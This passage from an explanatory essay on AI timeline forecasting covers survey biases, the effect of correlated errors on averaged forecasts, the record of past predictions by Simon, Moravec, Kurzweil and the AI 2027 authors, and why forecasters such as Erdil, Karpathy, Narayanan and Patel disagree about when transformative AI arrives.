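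Survey samples can also over-represent enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) examined an earlier survey with 170 respondents. The largest group, 72 people, came from an AGI conference and were the most willing to reply, while only 29 respondents were among the most cited AI researchers. Missing sceptics would make a survey's forecast dates too early, while missing company staff would make them too late. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI Impacts' samples.

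A clearer weakness of the newest survey is its age. Researchers answered it in December 2024, when the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 minutes. By the time AI Impacts published the results, that horizon had doubled nearly six times, to about a working week. The respondents might well give earlier dates today. Even the panel's answers predate METR's findings about Anthropic by six months.

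Company leaders have the most recent information but also a reason to exaggerate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts in 2025 fell far short of what leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has invited people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

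AI company leaders have a motive to exaggerate, but their forecasts may still be right. They see unreleased models months before academics do, and METR inspected Anthropic and found faster progress than most outsiders had expected. Even so, records that outsiders have checked deserve more weight than a date predicted by a chief executive.

### What averaging can repair

Averaging works well when people make independent mistakes, because those who guess too early offset those who guess too late. It works badly when everyone makes the same mistake. If each forecast is typically wrong by s years, and c is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of n forecasts is typically wrong by

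s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

Suppose each respondent's forecast is typically off by 20 years. If their errors were uncorrelated, the average of 1,580 forecasts would be off by about six months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by about 11 years, and a group of only 25 people would be almost as accurate. This invented example shows why a very large survey can give a precise answer that is far from the truth.

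AI forecasters' errors are almost certainly correlated, because forecasters read the same papers, look at the same charts and, on Metaculus, can see the community's median before entering their own predictions. A thousand forecasts influenced in this way contain much less information than a thousand independent ones, and their agreement makes the median look more certain than it is.

Delphi studies can reduce copying among experts. Participants answer anonymously, which reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Their answers are still limited by the evidence the group has. Researchers at MIT used this method in late 2025 with 272 experts on AI risk, as described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

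Averaging also hides how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

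AI researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of them how far their own date for HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% answered "a lot", although individual forecasts ranged from a few years to more than a century.

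## How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic, but most recent forecasts of AI test scores have been too low. This record partly supports two opposing claims. Critics often say that experts always expect too much too soon, and Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's view that people who warn of imminent AGI have been wrong "nearly without exception". Todd (2026) makes the opposite claim about the past 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

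### Forecasts for 1985, 2000 and 2010

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. More than forty years after his deadline, they still can't do most manual jobs. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty.

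Alan Turing's narrower prediction came closer. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation. Language models had clearly passed that level by 2024, roughly 25 years later than he expected.

These predictions are famous partly because they failed, and the typical researcher was apparently more cautious than Simon. In the early 1970s Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and most did not expect it within forty years.

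In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10^13 operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both speeds arrived early, but humanlike intelligence did not follow in either case. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could match it.

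Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call this kind of argument "Moore's law hence AI" and object that it works only if AI needs no new insights. Moravec's figure was also only for running a mind and left out the computation needed to train one. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025. At 10^13 operations a second, a run of that size would take more than 300,000 years.

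In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 operations a second. At the 2023 price of an H100 chip, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 operations a second, roughly 1/600 of that. His prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much more accurate, although the version he has bet on involves two-hour interviews.

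Kurzweil counted 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct, but volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong graded them more harshly. The volunteers judged more than half of the 2019 predictions in his 1999 book plainly false, a considerably worse result than for the book's 2009 predictions.

### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. They found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

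Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions. About a third of each group's forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away, which seemed to confirm the joke that AI is always twenty years off.

That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column that supposedly identified experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Its label "expert authority" covered both experts relying on intuition and non-experts relying on experts, so Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and pointed out that publishing the data had made it possible to find the mistake.

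Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by what the forecasters did.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, but the table can't show which was most accurate. People who think AGI is near are also more likely to choose to work on it.

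The original paper found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weak evidence against the others, because only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, and a 75-year forecast made in 1960 would not come due until 2035.

### Forecasts of test scores

Armstrong and Sotala expected forecasts of human-level AI to be poor, partly because experts need quick feedback to improve and these forecasts provide none for decades. Forecasts of test scores can be checked quickly.

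In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had resolved. Both groups underestimated AI on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results on those tests and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had expected AI to reach that standard in 2035 and experts in 2030, but it did so in 2025.

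A different group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025, about a year ahead. The forecasters were recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
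| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, which was unusually optimistic. Their benchmark forecasts were close on average, and one was too high. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate AI, and whether they do depends on who is forecasting.

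Todd compared forecasts from several groups, mainly ones made in 2025 by members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, including himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, but the other two forecasts were much too low. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a math test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026. He had also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% at the end of 2025.

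Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had guessed that the pace of progress would be halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He had also thought about gains on low scores in percentage points rather than doublings. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts about mathematical research were less accurate. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although confirming the result could take years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

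These misses aren't independent, because reasoning training raised scores in both mathematics and programming. A forecaster who underestimated it would miss on several benchmarks at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he is one of the people he is judging.

Most surprisingly, Todd suggests that whatever company leaders predicted for the next six months typically happened in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable. The predictions it counts as misses include that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The first fits Todd's rule for at least one company. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer (2026). The second is still wrong a year after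 its deadline. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, so it probably makes the industry look worse than a fair sample would.

Anthropic's forecast of extremely capable AI by early 2027 will soon provide a larger test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the numerical predictions in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual events. It estimates that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

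The authors got that figure by averaging within each category first and then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 0.75 instead.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 of that speed, the same events would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between the end of 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff.

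The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion, but a company valuation of $500 billion came four months later than predicted. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%. The time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published curve, because that curve contained an error.

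AI's contribution to research scored lowest, at 17%. One of the authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, came out a few months later. The low score therefore largely reflects a mistaken starting estimate and gives little evidence of how quickly AI's contribution grew.

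In July 2026 the project raised its estimate of overall progress to about 0.75 of the scenario's pace, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.8, the scenario's events for 2027 would run from June 2027 to August 2028. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

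This is a good record for such a specific scenario, though its authors graded it themselves and used benchmarks to measure coding ability. On the real tasks Naam examined, the scenario was far too optimistic.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors' own forecasts also changed. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and about 2030 by the end of 2025. In a post reported by Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, he wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. In 2026 he and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. The table gives their medians for an Automated Coder.

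| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November they both moved earlier again, and now expect the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

The forecasters changed their forecasts in 2026 mostly because of new evidence. Time horizons had doubled faster than they had assumed, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. In December 2025, they had moved their dates later, more because they corrected their own model than because of new evidence, so the dates depended heavily on the model as well as the data.

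Zvi thinks many of the November revisions, by these and other forecasters, were overdue. He asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what AI companies were already saying about their progress, and whether forecasters are too sensitive to a few points on one graph. Three successive revisions in the same direction support his view that the revisions were overdue, because forecasters who can predict which way they will next change their minds should change them now.

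The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a well-calibrated forecaster should change a probability, p, as news arrives. On average,

sum of squared changes in p = fall in p × (1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, cuts it to 30%, and then raises it to 70%. The squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. But p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, has fallen by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. The forecaster has moved five times as much as the rule allows on average, which suggests overreaction to news.

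One such swing could be bad luck, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have not published enough forecasts for a proper test, but their revisions can be roughly checked against their stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a two-year shift in his median is small by comparison. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and another revision as large as the one he made between December and August would cover more than half of it. He has responded to evidence, but his recent revisions suggest that the interval is too narrow.

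### Jobs, revenue and public concern

Predictions about AI's effects on society, by contrast, have often expected change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would read medical scans better than radiologists within about five years, and said hospitals should stop training radiologists. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he called that "way early".

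Hinton gave two reasons. The first was that when AI made reading scans cheaper, hospitals ordered more of them. If each radiologist reads twice as many scans and hospitals order twice as many, hospitals need the same number of radiologists. The second was that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients.

AI Digest's forecasters expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks why economic growth, employment and daily life have changed so little. The more cautious forecasts did well on economic effects. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

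AI revenue is an exception, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would bring in $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but their revenue had already passed that level by July. Use of AI at work also grew a little faster than expected, reaching 5.7% of tasks by the end of 2025 instead of the predicted 4%. Companies evidently buy and use AI long before they reorganise jobs around it.

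### From one year to twenty

Nearly all the scored forecasts looked ahead three years or less, and accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over twenty. Ajeya Cotra's error about algorithms, for example, would have been easy to miss at first. Her 30% annual growth rate and the 200% rate that Astral Codex Ten quotes give results that differ by a factor of 2.3 after one year, which might be mistaken for noise, but by a factor of 18 million after twenty.

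The main schools of thought also score about the same on short-term forecasts. Among AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this later.

Forecasts from ten years ago give some idea of which errors to expect. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would match people at writing a high-school essay by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. Language models could write such essays by 2023, while driverless trucks only began limited commercial runs in Texas in 2025. Progress was faster than expected on the task that needed only text, but not on the one that involved the physical world.

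A 20-year forecast of how AI will change society can therefore contain two opposite errors that partly cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects a capability in ten years and its main effects on employment five years after that. If the capability arrives in six years but the effects take another twelve, they come 18 years after the forecast instead of 15. The forecast is off by only three years, even though the capability came four years early and the lag was seven years longer than expected.

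## Why some forecasters expect years and others decades

People who expect AI to take over most intellectual work within a few years and people who expect it to take decades have made similarly accurate short-term forecasts. Forethought uses Dario Amodei and Ege Erdil to represent the two views. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, was looking at much the same evidence but expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years.

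### Erdil on revenue and computing power

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave about a 30% chance that AI would do all remote work within ten years. No benchmark measures progress towards that milestone, so he used revenue. He estimated that annual wages worldwide for work that people can do from home total about $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

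He expected AI revenue growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. For AI, he assumed that each doubling of revenue would cut the growth rate by about 30%.

His method can be rerun with newer figures. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning more than $100 billion a year. That would have to double about 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. The table shows how many years that would take.

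| Cut in growth rate with each doubling | If revenue doubles in the first year | If revenue starts by tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 18 years | 11 years |
| 30% | 33 years | 21 years |

The table shows that a mild slowdown adds only two or three years, so Erdil went too far in writing that any slowdown would give a multi-decade forecast. With his own figure of 30%, though, the forecast stays in the 2040s even if revenue starts by tripling each year, as OpenAI's recently has. Some slowdown is certain. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) noted in July that Anthropic's revenue would match world GDP in 2028 if it kept growing at the same rate.

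Erdil also expected AI to need, at first, at least as much computation as the people it replaces. His argument draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find arithmetic easy but struggle with abilities that evolution has refined in people, such as perception. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. Arvind Narayanan, who also expects slow change, calls the paradox "neither true nor useful" in an essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*.

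If each human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the world's eight billion brains together perform about 8 × 10^24. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform 4 × 10^21, or one two-thousandth as many. Erdil calculated that spending $10 trillion a year would more than close the gap in 20 years.

The hardware now looks likely to be ready before that date. If electricity for data centres and the efficiency of chips keep growing as they have, AI chips would match the combined computing power of all human brains around 2036. Replacing remote workers would take less computing power, because only some people work remotely. But having enough chips doesn't guarantee software that can do the jobs.

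Erdil also pointed out that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, roughly the world's output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release. It probably still hasn't risen much. A rough estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer 2026 is $10,000 to $17,000 per chip, assuming their computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year since the end of 2025. Their revenue has grown rapidly mostly because they run far more chips.

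In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, he expected that AI would need 40 years to be able to do 99% of remote jobs, while Ajeya Cotra expected 13 and Daniel Kokotajlo four. By April 2025 he had already moved his date for a similar milestone from about 2063 to about 2045. He does not appear to have published a new forecast in 2026.

### Karpathy and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, based his forecast on the abilities and reliability that AI agents still lacked. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents "just don't work" as employees because they couldn't use computers well or remember what they had learned from one job to the next. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years, though he described this estimate as an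 intuition from 15 years in the field.

Karpathy learned from self-driving cars to distrust demonstrations. A truck drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and he had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, but by 2025 there were still few driverless cars on the road. He attributes the delay to a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. His team at Tesla managed two or three of these steps in five years. At that pace, the four steps from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years.

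METR's trend implies a similar pace. On its curve for Claude Opus 4.5, raising the success rate on a task of fixed length from 90% to 99% takes nearly six doublings of the time horizon, or about two years if the horizon doubles every four months. The curve for Claude Mythos Preview is steeper and implies about 14 months for the same gain. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the success rates METR reports, but they show that a forecaster can accept rapid growth in time horizons and still expect very reliable AI to take years longer.

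Karpathy thinks the comparison with self-driving also holds for important software, where a mistake can do serious harm, for example by exposing millions of people's personal data. Patel objected that language models already have much of the common sense that self-driving engineers had to build, and that copying a model is far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much more easily than anything physical, but wasn't sure how much common sense the models have, since they still make mistakes and have many gaps.

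He soon changed his mind about whether agents were useful. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, but that agents wrote 80% of it in December. He still advised programmers to watch agents "like a hawk" because they build on wrong assumptions without checking them. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that he joined the company in May 2026 to use Claude to speed up pre-training research. He therefore now has a stake in the outcome.

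Karpathy does not seem to have given a new date for AGI. His change of mind is compatible with the march of nines, because a programmer who checks an agent's work can benefit from it long before the agent is reliable enough to work alone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different prediction, about AI's effects on society. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI may matter as much as electricity but will transform the economy over decades, because much has to happen before a new capability can be used profitably.

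Adoption figures for 2026 give this view some support. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). The share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates but only 16.2% across the poorer countries of the "Global South". This is fast adoption for a period of less than four years since ChatGPT's release, but the figure includes people who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question. Karpathy guesses that about 20 million people, or 0.25% of the world, use the best models for professional work such as programming.

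There is less evidence on productivity. Software is the best early test, because programmers adopted AI first. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote, without giving figures, that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefits to users are unclear. METR's survey of technical workers also suggests a moderate gain.

Narayanan expects companies to hand over to AI any work they understand well enough to specify, leaving people the hard-to-define work between those tasks. If that remaining work takes a fifth of an employee's time, automating everything else makes the employee at most five times as productive. For the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, it could take no more than about 8% of their time.

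He also sees a danger for research. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could worsen the slowdown if researchers use similar models and end up with similar ideas.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main prediction but attached a condition to it. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said their framework is correct "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example because AI starts improving itself. In September he added that agents might soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgment, though he did not expect this to remove the need for people.

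### Fast adoption inside AI companies

AI companies can use their products in their own research before hospitals or law firms adopt them. Karpathy estimates that only about 5,000 people have access to the strongest internal systems. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as writing in October that most professionals see "only a modest uplift" while a few see "the curve going vertical". He thinks AI improves fastest where software can check the results and where companies can earn the most, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, and AI research largely meets both conditions.

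Patel (2026) changed his forecast partly for this reason. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He cites OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over a single summer. That shows very fast adoption, but spending doesn't measure how much useful research the agents did.

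Patel's main argument is still the comparison between AI research and mathematics. There is little evidence that AI can ask important new mathematical questions, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a method works and rarely needs a new theory. As an example, he cites an AI researcher he knows who believes someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

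The example is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight, because in 2015 nobody knew which of many possible combinations would succeed. AI can propose more combinations than people can, but a company still needs chips to test them.

Patel and Narayanan disagree less about ordinary work. When a reader objected that he used AI all day and saw no such gains, Patel (2026) accepted in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models' poor ability to learn limits their productivity. He also rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, but he expects automated AI researchers to remove such weaknesses.

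Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can build AGI inside a laboratory. If they can, slow adoption would delay AI's effects on society but not AGI itself. If AI has to learn from years of experience in real workplaces, slow adoption would delay AGI too.

### Where the two forecasts differ

The table compares a typical forecaster who expects 2027 with one who expects 2050.

| Point | Expects 2027 | Expects 2050 |
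|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | AI that can do all remote work or outperform professionals in every desk job |
| Transfer from tests to real work | Real work lags behind tests by a few years at most | Vague goals, learning on the job and high reliability each take many more years |
| Research feedback | AI already speeds up progress, and its contribution will grow quickly | Shortages of experiments and real-world data keep the feedback weak |
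| Growth of inputs after 2030 | Hardly matters, because the milestone comes first | Slows down, which spreads the remaining progress over decades |
| Ceilings | Far above human ability | Often also far above human ability, but slow to reach |

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different milestones. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060, at least ten years after his date for AI that can do remote work. But forecasters still disagree when the milestones are similar. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone close to Erdil's remote-work one, will arrive before 2028.

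Different views about where AI capabilities will level off explain very little of the disagreement over timing. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they expect explosive economic growth, although they think an intelligence explosion is implausible. In Erdil's view, AI must automate much of the economy before the economy can produce the chips and data needed for faster progress. The slowdown in inputs after 2030 matters only if the milestone has not arrived by then.

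That leaves transfer and feedback, which are closely connected. If AI research consists mostly of well-defined tasks, AI could automate it early and then work on its own weaknesses in other areas. Erdil thinks research is as messy as other jobs, so he doesn't expect AI to automate it much earlier than remote work in general. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

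Current evidence is consistent with both short and long forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% time horizon of only hours or days. Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure that gap are still rather odd experiments, such as a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

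### Two possible worlds

A simple example shows how a disagreement about feedback can turn into a disagreement of a decade or more. In world A, AI speeds up its own development, and the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. In world B, the feedback is weak and the yearly chance is 3%. If w is the weight, or probability, that a forecaster gives to world A, then

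chance within n years = w × (1 − 0.7^n) + (1 − w) × (1 − 0.97^n)

| Weight on world A | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 62% | 73% | Between 5 and 6 years |
| 20% | 28% | 40% | 56% | Between 15 and 16 years |

The two forecasters expect the same outcomes in each world, so their medians are ten years apart only because they disagree about which world they are in.

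Five years without the milestone would be some evidence for world B, because the chance of that is 17% in world A and 86% in world B. A forecaster who began with equal weights would cut the weight on world A to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.86), or about 16%. That forecaster would then put the chance of the milestone arriving in the following five years at 25%, close to the more sceptical forecaster's estimate today.

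News can move a forecast just as far in the other direction. If the sceptical forecaster reads a report that is five times as likely to appear in world A as in world B, the weight on world A rises from 20% to 56%, and the median falls from over 15 years to under five. Large revisions like those after METR's November report are not necessarily a sign of panic, if the evidence really is that much more likely in one world than in the other.

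### Planning for several paths

Governments have to plan before forecasters settle this argument. The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

The table shows roughly how much those paths differ. The calculations are illustrative and not from that report. They start from a 50% time horizon of one working week in September 2026.

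| Path | Assumed doubling time | 50% time horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | No more doublings | One working week |
| Slows | 14 months | About three working months |
| Continues | 4 months | About 140 working years |
| Accelerates | 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | Infinite from January 2030 |

Some decisions don't require choosing between these paths. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the milestone arrived within five years. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival by then is above 10%. In the two-world example, that chance is 49% with equal weights and 28% with a weight of 20% on world A. Even someone certain of world B would put it at 14%, so all three forecasters should buy the precaution. If it cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and only the forecaster with equal weights should buy it.
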